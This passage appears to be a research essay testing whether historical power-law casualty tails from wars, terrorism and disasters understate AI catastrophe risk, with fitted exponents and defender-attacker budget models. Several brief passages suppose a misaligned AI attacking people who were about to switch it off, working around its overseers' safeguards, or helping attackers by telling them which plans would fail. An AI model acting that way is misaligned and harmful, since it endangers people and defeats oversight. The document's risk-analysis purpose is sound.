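# Optimizing adversaries and historical casualty tails: does deliberate harm follow the record of past disasters?

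## Casualty tails and three kinds of harm

A casualty tail is the part of a distribution of death tolls that describes the rare, largest events. Wars, terrorist attacks, epidemics and natural disasters all have one, and in the record of wars a few conflicts between great powers dominate the total number of deaths. Forecasters use these tails to estimate the chance of disasters larger than any on record, and some also apply the method to catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. A common objection is that an AI, or a person equipped with one, could choose what to attack and how, unlike an earthquake. This objection rests on several separate claims about past and future attackers, each of which could be false independently of the others.

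### Heavy tails and power laws

Many familiar quantities cluster around a typical value. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contrasts adult heights with city sizes. The average American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme adults differ from the mean by a factor of only about two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but this average is of little use because a large share of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude bigger. City sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that values far above the average are rare but common enough to matter. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) calculates that if heights were distributed the same way, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire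 State Building.

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution with an especially simple form. Its probability density is

p(x) ∝ x^−α

where x is the size of an event (here, its death toll) and α is the tail exponent. The density grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the formula needs a lower cut-off, x_min, and only events of at least that size belong to the tail. For questions of risk, the useful quantity is the chance that a tail event reaches size x or more. Integrating the density from x upwards gives

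P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Some publications report α and others report the survival exponent, α − 1. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the probability of exceeding a given size by another factor of ten for every tenfold increase in that size.

Suppose that α = 2 and that the tail begins at 100 deaths. The survival exponent is then 1. One tail event in ten kills at least 1,000 people, one in a hundred kills at least 10,000, and one in a thousand kills at least 100,000. Each tenfold step divides the chance by the same number, wherever on the scale it starts. A larger α means a thinner tail:

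| Tail exponent α | Survival exponent | At least 10 times x_min | At least 1,000 times x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The case of α = 2 resembles the historical record for large catastrophes. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a blog post that compiles wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, puts the rate of events that kill 1% of the world's population within a decade at about 2% a year since 1500. For events that kill 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, so events ten times as large are about a tenth as frequent. The pattern breaks down below 1%. Extending it would predict an event that kills 0.1% of humanity about once every five years, but the record has one about every twelve. The post leaves open whether smaller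 disasters went unreported or the true curve is not a power law.

### Extending the line beyond the record

The survival formula is a downward-sloping straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. A forecaster estimates the chance of an event larger than any yet seen by fitting this line to the recorded tail and extending it.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance of an attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York, which killed 2,749 people. A simple version of their calculation starts the tail at 10 deaths and sets α at 2.4. The chance that a tail event kills at least 2,749 people is then (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The database contains 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number of attacks on that scale is about 0.38, and the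 chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%. For their full calculation, they removed the New York attack from the data, leaving a largest event of about 500 deaths. They then refitted the curve to thousands of resampled copies of the record and tried two heavy-tailed distributions besides the power law. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%.

That extension reaches between five and six times past the largest remaining event. Other studies go much further. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study for insurers, extends fitted power laws to cyber losses 1,000 times the largest in its data. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends the observed trend in power cuts to the largest blackout physically possible. The paper's justification is that the worst possible blackout has probably not happened yet. That is a fair reason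 to extend the line past the recorded blackouts, but it does not show that the slope stays the same.

The longest extrapolations from past casualties reach human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, make what they call a "naive power law extrapolation". They use a survival exponent of 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, and so estimate the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people at (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. They assume that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks of that size would cause extinction, which gives an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million. The same method gives 5 in ten million for biological warfare.

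Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applies such figures to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The document gathers many reference classes, which are sets of past events that might serve as a starting point for a forecast. One class consists of known extinction threats and includes power-law estimates of the chance that bioterrorism or biowarfare kills 8 billion people. No estimate in this class puts the fifty-year risk above 0.056%. Another class extrapolates from the frequency of critical incidents with existing AI systems to an incident that kills everyone. It yields at most about 0.1% over fifty years, and Freitas-Groff calls the fit tenuous and poor. Other classes, such as the effect of humans on other species, give far higher estimates.

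A pure power law has no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive. To account for this, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, convert bounded war deaths into an unbounded "dual" variable, analyse its tail, and use the result to recover the mean of the original variable. Their estimate is considerably larger than the average of the wars on record. Other limits may apply long before the whole population is dead. Where something stops the larger events, the curve bends below the power law's straight line, producing a truncated tail.

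When a curve is extended far beyond the historical data, the choice of curve can matter more than everything else. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to deaths from terrorism and war as a share of world population, and arrived at annual extinction probabilities described as "astronomically low". Millett and Snyder-Beattie used similar historical data and got figures near one in a million.

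All these methods also assume that the future resembles the period that supplied the data. Clauset and Woodard state this explicitly. Their model treats the process behind attacks as stationary, does not account for who the attackers are, and gives probabilities that already reflect whatever police forces and governments did to prevent attacks. The assumption is more modest for an earthquake fault than for harm that somebody plans.

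### Sources of harm that choose and sources that do not

When a hailstorm crosses a row of vegetable gardens, it flattens whatever is in its path. The storm is an indifferent process, meaning a source of harm that does not select its targets, so the damage depends on where the hail happens to fall.

Now suppose a vandal wants to ruin the town's vegetable show. He notes which plots hold the likely winners, learns that every gardener draws water from the same tank, and puts weedkiller in it the night before the last watering. He is an optimizing adversary, meaning an agent that searches for the targets and methods that do the most damage.

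An indifferent optimizer effectively pursues a goal other than harm, but harms others as a by-product. For example, a builder who has bought a set of vegetable plots for a car park levels every one because she needs a flat surface. Such an agent can be more destructive than an enemy, since the size of the loss depends on how much its project requires and on whether anyone can stop it. Freitas-Groff describes how humans have driven other species to extinction in similar terms, as expansion into an ecosystem without regard to the neighbours.

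The labels depend on what a source of harm selects for, so more than one can apply to the same actor. An army that picks its targets is an adversary to the soldiers it shells. If it also requisitions a province's grain and the villagers starve, it harms them as a side effect, as the builder harmed the vegetables. Epidemics are harder to classify. Natural selection favours strains of a pathogen that spread, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that spreading and killing often trade off against each other. A natural epidemic therefore counts here as an indifferent process, but a pathogen that somebody designed to kill does not.

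### People who use AI and AI that acts for itself

The phrase "AI-caused catastrophe" covers at least two situations. A human attacker may use AI as a tool, or a misaligned AI, one with goals that its developers and users did not intend, may act on its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates misuse from misalignment by whether the person or the system has the bad intent. It puts mistakes, which involve no adversary, in a separate category. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should drastically reduce them.

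The expert report summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* groups these harms differently from DeepMind. It lists malicious use as one category but places possible loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliability. Under that grouping, a misaligned AI resembles a faulty machine, for which a record of accidents might be a reasonable guide, whereas under DeepMind's it resembles an opponent.

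Misuse and misalignment differ in which of the old limits on casualties remain. A human attacker with an AI still has human motives. He may want publicity, fear retaliation or balk at killing children, and the AI mainly supplies skill and labour that he lacked. A misaligned AI might have none of those hesitations, but it might also have no wish to kill anyone. It could be an optimizing adversary that attacked people because they stood in its way or were about to switch it off, or an indifferent optimizer that took land, energy or materials that people need to live. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making an AI follow its users' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because the users may have terrible goals.

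### The argument in four premises

Freitas-Groff briefly raises the objection as a reason to distrust the comparison of AGI with known extinction threats, arguing that AGI is "agential" and so likely to do more damage than accidental risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a related point about biological attacks. They write that non-state groups have so far lacked the capability for a catastrophic attack, and that models based on history don't account for the technology that could provide it.

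1. *An agent that chooses ends nearer to the maximum achievable harm than a chance process does.* The maximum here is the casualty ceiling, the largest death toll that a given kind of attacker could achieve in given conditions. The premise fails if attackers who were free to choose, and who tried to kill as many people as possible, came no closer to that ceiling than accidents do.
2. *Restraint, bargaining, capability limits and defenders held past human attackers down.* Restraint is an attacker's choice to do less harm than it could, and a capability limit is a lack of skill, people, money, time or access. The premise fails if the record already includes plenty of attackers who were able, willing and unopposed, and their death tolls look like everyone else's.
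3. *A capable AI, or a person equipped with one, would lack enough of these limits to matter.* The premise fails if the limits that did most of the work in the past are ones that AI leaves in place or strengthens, for instance by helping defenders as much as attackers.
4. *No other ceiling binds at a similar level.* The premise fails if some physical or practical obstacle would stop even a highly capable attacker at about the death tolls already on record.

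If all four hold, historical tails understate the risk.

The importance of each premise depends on which historical data the forecaster used. Premise 1 provides much of the case against a forecast based on earthquakes and floods, because nobody chose the targets of those disasters. In data on wars and terrorist attacks, human choice already shaped every death toll, so a forecast based on that data can be too low only if past adversaries faced limits that future adversaries will not. Premises 2 and 3 concern those limits.

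Premise 1 also needs rewording for an indifferent optimizer. Such an agent tries to maximize its own goal, and the number of deaths depends on what that goal requires, so an agent whose goal requires little from the world may harm nobody.

The conclusion is about how deadly an event is once it happens, but how often such events happen can change a forecast just as much. Using a power-law tail fitted to the same record, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 12% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 if the world saw about 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 94% chance if it saw 10,000. An AI that made attacks more frequent without making the worst of them any worse would also raise the risk of catastrophe, even if all four premises were false.

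## Whether deliberate attacks have had a heavier tail than natural disasters

Single terrorist attacks have had a lighter tail than natural disasters such as earthquakes and storms. Very deadly attacks are rarer, relative to moderately deadly ones, than very deadly disasters are. One might expect the opposite if attackers who choose their targets come closer to the maximum achievable harm than chance does. Whole wars, which add up many attacks, have a tail about as heavy as that of disasters.

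### The fitted exponents

Clauset and colleagues took their attacks from the database of the US National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). Each entry covers one attack on one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 take up three entries. The database lists 9,101 attacks with at least one death between 1968 and June 2006. A power law with an exponent (α) of 2.38 fitted the 547 attacks above a cut-off of 12 deaths. Counting the injured with the dead gave an exponent of 2.48, above a cut-off of 47 casualties. The exponent of 2.4 that Clauset and Woodard used comes from a later edition of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007.

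Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, applied one method to both wars and disasters. Their conflict data came from the Correlates of War project, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, and their disaster data from the international database EM-DAT. The power-law exponents were 1.54 to 1.64 for wars and conflicts, 1.51 for earthquakes and 1.65 for storms. They also plotted terrorist attacks from 1910 to July 2016 and found no similar power law. The attacks came from a Wikipedia list of violent events by death toll, which probably leaves out most small attacks, so this result is weak evidence against the pattern in the much larger MIPT record.

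Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted a separate curve to the sizes of the clashes, bombings and massacres within each of 273 armed conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1. For the 331 that killed more than 25,000 people, they estimated a shape parameter, ξ, of about 1.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent (1 + 1/ξ) of about 1.67.

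| Type of event | Source | Period | Cut-off (deaths) | α | Chance that a tail event is at least ten times a given size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 1968–2006 | 12 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1968–2007 | 10 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Single events within conflicts | Spagat and colleagues | 1989–2016 | varies | 2.5 (median) | 3% |
| Wars (Correlates of War) | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1816–2007 | 3,000 | 1.63 | 23% |
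| Conflicts (PRIO) | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1946–2008 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 29% |
| Conflicts (Uppsala) | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1989–2014 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 23% |
| Wars | Cirillo and Taleb | 1–2015 | 25,000 | 1.67 | 22% |
| Earthquakes | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1900–2013 | 1,000 | 1.51 | 31% |
| Storms | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.65 | 22% |
| Wildfires | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1900–2013 | 50 | 1.51 | 31% |
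| Miscellaneous accidents | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.81 | 15% |
| All disasters | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1900–2013 | 5,000 | 1.48 | 33% |

The difference between the casualty tails of attacks and earthquakes grows quickly with size. An exponent of 2.4 predicts that one or two of every 1,000 terrorist attacks that kill at least 20 people will kill at least 2,000. For earthquakes, an exponent of 1.51 predicts that about 95 of every 1,000 that kill at least 2,000 people will kill at least 200,000.

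The earthquake tail starts at a much larger size than the terrorism tail, so the two slopes describe different ranges. The tails for storms, wildfires and accidents start at sizes closer to those for attacks, but their exponents are still well below 2.4.

A power law with an exponent above 2 has a finite mean. With α = 2.4 and a lower cut-off of 10 deaths, for example, the average tail event kills 35 people. When the exponent is 2 or below, the mean is infinite unless the size of events is capped, and the expected death toll then depends on the cap. Every war and disaster exponent in the table is 2 or below. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb set the cap at the world population of 2015, 7.2 billion. After scaling past death tolls up to that population, they estimated a mean of about 37 million deaths for conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people, roughly twice the average of the recorded cases.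 No war in their data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, so the record provides little evidence of how the curve behaves near the cap.

Becerra, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Natural disasters, casualties and power laws*, found that casualties in disasters from 1980 to 2005 followed power laws worldwide and on most continents. The slopes were "much smaller" than those for modern wars and terrorism, which means that disasters had the heavier tail. They left the reason open. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, by contrast, found wars and disasters almost equally heavy-tailed. The results probably differ because the researchers counted different things as one event. Johnson had recently fitted a power law to casualties in single clashes in Colombia and Iraq, with an exponent near 2.5, whereas Chatterjee and Chakrabarti used much larger units.

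### Single attacks and whole wars

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti label their Uppsala data "battle", but the set has only 1,306 entries for 1989 to 2014. The Uppsala programme's list of individual events has 135,181 entries for 1989 to 2016. An entry in the smaller set must therefore combine many clashes.

The tail is thinner when researchers look at individual clashes. In the 2018 survey by Spagat and colleagues, the median exponent was 2.5, and 95% of conflicts fell between 1.6 and 4.0. The survey also covered 60 terrorist groups with at least 30 attacks each, and their exponents clustered near 2.5 as well. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* reports that exponents for different parts of the armed conflict in Colombia vary broadly around 2.5, and that they vary with which armed groups were fighting.

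Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, used a simulation to show how events with exponents near 2.5 can add up to wars with exponents near 1.6. They generated 1,000 wars and drew an exponent for each from a bell curve centred on 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They drew each war's number of events from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, and each event's death toll from a power law with that war's exponent. They then summed the tolls for each war, took samples of 100 wars to imitate an incomplete historical record, and fitted a power law to the totals in each sample. Most of the resulting exponents lay between 1.5 and 1.7, the range that other researchers have found for real wars.

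The flattening comes from a few wars that happen to combine a low exponent with a large number of events, which gives them enormous totals that stretch the tail. If all wars instead had the same exponent and about the same number of events, a very large total would usually come from one very large event, and far enough into the tail the totals would have the same slope as the events. The finding held when Spagat and colleagues varied the spread of exponents, the cut-off and the number of events, but it still has no mathematical proof. Restrepo, Spagat and colleagues tried to derive it in *A Computational Science Approach to Understanding Human Conflict* and failed, and they describe it as an open problem.

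A forecast depends heavily on whether the unit is a single attack or a whole war. For an attacker who can strike only once before defenders respond, the exponent for single attacks is the better starting point. It implies that an event in the tail that reaches a given size has about a 4% chance of reaching ten times that size. An attacker who can keep striking for years is more like a party to a war, and for wars the chance is about 23%.

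What counts as one war or one disaster is partly a matter of convention, though. Cirillo and Taleb point out that historians group many separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, which creates very large wars that may not have been single events. The "all disasters" category in disaster records also mixes different kinds of event. It includes earthquakes, which are comparable to single attacks, as well as epidemics and droughts, and a long drought is more like a war.

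### Intent, weapons and the slope

Intent could make attacks much deadlier without changing the tail exponent. If every attack killed three times as many people, the line on the logarithmic chart would shift sideways but keep its slope. At α = 2.4, the chance of an attack exceeding a given death toll in the tail would rise almost fivefold.

Suicide bombings are a partial example of how a thin tail can be compatible with attackers who choose their methods well. In the data of Clauset and colleagues, they caused 41 deaths and injuries on average, against 14 for other bombings, but leaving them out changed the exponent for attacks with explosives only from 2.52 to 2.55. The attackers may have had weak weapons, or may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

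Some kinds of attack do have heavier tails. For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93. Clauset and colleagues, counting the injured as well as the dead, found 2.02 for attacks in the industrialised countries of the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere. They also separated attacks by weapon:

| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | α |
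|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 |
| Other, including the 11 September attacks | 1,000 | 2.17 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 |

Chemical and biological attacks have an exponent of 1.5, which makes their tail as heavy as that of earthquakes. This fits the idea that more powerful means of attack produce heavier tails, but the estimate is based on only 19 attacks. The largest is the sarin gas attack in Tokyo, for which the database lists 5,012 casualties, a figure Clauset and colleagues consider too high. Most of these casualties were injuries, so the exponent is weak evidence about deaths. Chemical and biological attacks were so rare that Clauset and Woodard estimated only a 2% chance of one on the scale of the New York attack between 1968 and 2007, compared with 37% for explosives.

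The OECD figure has a different weakness, because eight countries account for 84% of the attacks in that group. Clauset and colleagues conclude that political reasons for targeting those countries must matter as well as their level of industrial development.

### How firm the estimates are

Other curves besides a power law also fit the terrorism data. Clauset and colleagues rejected a log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard later compared the curves above 10 deaths and could not determine which fit better. They also tried a stretched exponential, which falls off faster than a power law at the largest sizes. The choice of curve explains much of the variation in their estimates of the probability of an attack on the scale of the September 11 attack in New York. With the cut-off fixed at 10 deaths, they estimated a probability of 30% using the power law, 19% using the stretched exponential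 and 11% using the log-normal. When they let the cut-off vary, the power-law estimate rose to 35%, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%.

The 2018 survey by Spagat and colleagues supports the power law over the log-normal. They used a third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest, and the power law gave narrower predictions with little or no loss of accuracy. But they compared the two curves on events of 10 and 15 deaths, and their power-law predictions were worse for very large events because there are so few of them. Their test therefore cannot show which curve to extend to thousands of deaths.

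Clauset and Woodard also had few large events to work with. After they set the New York attack aside, the largest was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq. In a smaller group of attacks, moving the cut-off can change the estimate greatly. For OECD countries, they estimated a 3% chance of an attack on the scale of the one in New York when the cut-off was free to vary, and 22.5% when they set it at 10 deaths.

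Changes in record-keeping also affect the exponent. Before 1998 the MIPT database covered mainly international attacks, and the exponent in successive two-year windows stayed near 2. It rose to about 2.5 once the database included many more domestic attacks. Clauset and colleagues suspect that large events had looked too common because many domestic attacks were missing. The exponent of 1.93 for international attacks comes from the same early years, so the heavier tail may partly reflect which attacks the compilers recorded.

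Clauset and Woodard also fitted the curve to the Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition and includes a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda in 1994. The best-fitting exponent was 2.91 above 39 deaths, which implies a thinner tail than in the MIPT data. Yet the estimated chance of an attack as large as the one in New York was higher, at 53%, with an interval from 11.5% to 85%. When they refitted the curve to resampled copies of the data, the exponents clustered around 2.93 and about 2.4, with the second more common. The database also contains too many round numbers, such as 100 and 200 deaths, which suggests that reporters or compilers were guessing.

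Event data from wars are also flawed because some entries combine several incidents, such as all the bodies that reached a Baghdad morgue in one month. In the Uppsala data for Angola, 36% of entries combine incidents. Spagat and colleagues (2019) report that removing these entries raised the goodness-of-fit value for a power law from 0.14 to 0.81, where low values are evidence against a power law.

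Records of whole wars are poor too, but the conclusion that their tail is very heavy is more robust. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb drew 100,000 samples that left out up to 10% of the large wars, and the exponent stayed below 2 in more than 99% of them. It went above 2 only when most of the wars left out were among the very largest, such as the world wars.

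The disaster figures cover more than a century, during which annual deaths fell. Mixing deadlier and safer decades may flatten the slope, as mixing different wars does. All these uncertainties make the size of the gap between attacks and disasters uncertain, but they do not easily eliminate it. Even an exponent of 2 for terrorism gives a 10% chance of a tenfold larger event, about a third of the chance for earthquakes.

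### Fits from the wars since 2023

Several recent estimates of the slope come from researchers who explain it with a "fusion–fission" model. In this model, groups of fighters merge into larger clusters and scatter when they sense danger, and the death toll of an attack is proportional to the size of the cluster that carries it out. The model gives an exponent of 2.5 when any two fighters can link up, for example by phone, and 2.0 when they can link up only with others nearby. The fighters in the model don't search for the most damaging target. If the model is right, the slope for single attacks mainly reflects how fighters organise and is little evidence of how well they choose targets.

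Huo, Manrique and colleagues (2024), in *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution*, applied the model to violence in and around Israel and the Palestinian territories. The exponent for Gaza and the West Bank fell from 2.6 to 2.0 after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which raises the chance of a tenfold larger event from 2.5% to 10%. They attribute the change to the confined battlefield and the danger of using long-range communications. A simpler explanation may be heavy Israeli bombardment of a crowded territory, since the data include people killed by either side.

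In *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) fitted power laws to deaths per event in nine periods of fighting between 2023 and 2025. The exponents ranged from 2.48 to 3.50, which mostly indicates thinner tails than in the older terrorism data. The fits are poor, since deaths in eight of the nine periods depart from a power law by more than chance would easily explain. The minimum death tolls used in the fits range from 1 to 13, so small events dominate the estimates. The data come from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which has had a practice of entering 10 deaths when the true number is unknown. Spagat and colleagues (2019), including Johnson, used earlier data from Yemen to illustrate the artificial spike this creates.

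Abdou and Johnson also use a more flexible version of the model, which allows exponents from about 1.5, for fighters who stay together in large, army-like formations, to about 3.5, for scattered guerrillas. Most conflicts fall within this wide range, so the model is hard to refute. Even the lowest of the new estimates for recent wars, 2.0 for Gaza and the West Bank, still implies a thinner tail than Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found for any type of disaster they examined.

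## How a chosen attack differs from a random hazard

An attacker can look at the defences before deciding where to strike, so nobody can estimate what he will do without considering those defences. Risk analysts call this a strategic risk, a risk from an agent whose choices depend on what the defender does. Danger that comes from chance, such as an earthquake, is a probabilistic risk. A seismologist can estimate how often a fault slips without knowing how well the houses above it are built.

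A strategic risk doesn't require malice. Suppose a builder who wants land for a car park takes only the vegetable plots without fences. She is responding to the gardeners' precautions, though she bears them no grudge. Similarly, a misaligned AI that harmed people only as a by-product would still pose a strategic risk if it worked around its overseers' safeguards.

### Two sites and one budget

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. She should concentrate the money on the sites where it prevents the most harm if the hazard is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if an attacker chooses the target.

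Suppose a disaster at site A would kill 100 people and one at site B would kill 80. One unit of money saves one life at A or two lives at B, and the defender has 35 units. If the threat is a storm that is equally likely to hit either site, she should spend everything on B, where it saves more lives. Deaths at B fall to 10, and the average death toll falls from 90 to 55. But an attacker who sees this plan will attack A and kill 100 people, as many as if she had spent nothing.

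| Defence | Deaths at A | Deaths at B | Average from the storm | Deaths from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| All 35 units on B | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| In proportion to possible deaths (19.4 on A, 15.6 on B) | 81 | 49 | 65 | 81 |
| 30 units on A, 5 on B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The last plan is the best one against the attacker. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives the general rule. Let b be the loss at an unprotected site and a the reduction that one unit of money buys there. The defender spends (b − θ)/a on each site whose loss is above a ceiling θ and nothing on the rest, choosing θ so that this uses up the budget. Here θ is 70, because (100 − 70)/1 + (80 − 70)/2 = 35, the full budget. Against either threat, proportional allocation, which Golany and colleagues describe as common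 practice, does worse than the best plan for that threat.

The defender minimises the average loss when the threat is a storm and the maximum loss when it is an attacker. With only two sites, the maximum is not far above the average, but the gap can widen when an attacker searches through many options. In the last row, a good defence removes the benefit of choosing a target, since both sites lose 70 and the attacker would do just as well picking one at random. If the threat turns out to be a storm, however, this defence results in 15 more deaths on average.

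### Why an attack has no fixed probability

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has assessed terrorism with methods that engineers developed for nuclear reactor accidents. A common formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the consequences. DHS has also used event trees, which are diagrams that assign a probability to each branch of a sequence of events. In 2008 the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised this practice on the grounds that event trees alone cannot model intelligent adversaries.

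Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argued that expected consequences are still a useful first indicator of risk if the analyst models the attacker's choices, using expert judgement or other tools such as game theory. In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorists as well as natural hazards.

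Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. If a defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker obtains the list, he might avoid the top two because he expects guards, avoid the bottom two because he expects to fail, and choose the third. The attacks the experts ranked most likely would then never happen. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would correctly predict his choice. An attacker who waits until he is nearly certain of success will also succeed more often than one who strikes at even odds, although both face the same defences.

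Keeping the analysis secret does not remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. Both sides know these figures, and B looks like the obvious choice. But the attacker may be able to find out before he acts whether a plan would work. The expected deaths below follow from Brown and Cox's numbers:

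| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, light protection against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that he tries A could thus be 0%, 30% or 40%, and the defender can't tell which from what they know about the plans. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across such possibilities, which here means protecting against both plans.

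They also describe the last case as the least risky for the defender, because the attacker gives up 28% of the time. Attempts do become less likely, but successful attacks become more likely, at 72% compared with 60% for an attacker who can find out little. Expected deaths also rise, even if the defender picks the best plan for each case. An AI could therefore make a group deadlier just by telling it which of its plans would fail.

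Rassler, Clark and Morrow (2025) partly side with the probabilistic approach in *Danger Zone*, a more recent review. They point out that an attacker can exploit analysts' probabilities only if he knows how they assigned them. They also argue that the criticism, taken to its conclusion, would rule out calculating any probabilities. They prefer Bayesian methods, in which analysts start with an estimate and update it as evidence arrives. Their point about the attacker's knowledge answers the example of the five ranked attacks, but not the example of plans A and B, in which the attacker never needs to see the defender's analysis.

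Game theory has its own weakness because many of its models assume complete information and full rationality. Ezell and colleagues, quoted in *Danger Zone*, warn that its insights "could be for the wrong game in the first place". The two camps are closer than they sound. Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what an attacker might learn, for instance with a decision tree, but they object to replacing that model with a single probability based on what the defender knows.

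### Terrorism and natural disasters together

Governments have to protect people from storms and attackers out of the same budget. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled this choice with an attacker who decides both where to attack and how much effort to make. Extra protection may lead him to work harder to make up for his lower chance of success, or to do less because attacking is no longer worthwhile. If he works harder, the protection prevents less damage than a model that holds his effort constant would predict.

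The best defense also depends on the number of targets. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the defender of a single target does best to spend 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. When they add a second target that the attacker values 30 times as much, he moves all his effort to it. The defender then does best to spend nothing protecting the first target from terrorism, 0.4 units protecting it from disasters, and 0.5 units protecting the second target from terrorism.

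Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening many separate targets becomes less worthwhile as their number grows, because the attacker can move to one with weaker defences. This does not apply to intelligence or border security, which can protect many targets at once. They suggest that DHS may have put too much emphasis on terrorism relative to natural disasters. Their conclusion is compatible with Golany and colleagues' advice to spread money against an attacker, which concerned dividing a fixed budget for a single kind of threat. Zhuang and Bier intended their results as qualitative and assumed that each side knows how much the other values every target.

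### What past frequencies leave out

A base rate is how often an event occurred in some set of past cases. For an attack, it partly reflects the defences and the attackers' knowledge at the time, so a forecaster who treats it as a fixed property of the threat can make large errors.

Suppose that the attacker and the defender of sites A and B choose at the same time, as in the model of Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, the defender spends 30 units on A and 5 on B, and the attacker strikes A two-thirds of the time. After many attacks, an analyst might treat those frequencies as fixed and calculate the effect of moving all the money to B. Expected deaths would be two-thirds of 100 plus one-third of 10, or 70, the same as before, so the move would look harmless. But once attackers noticed it, they would always strike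 A and kill 100.

Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented a record of two types of attack by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

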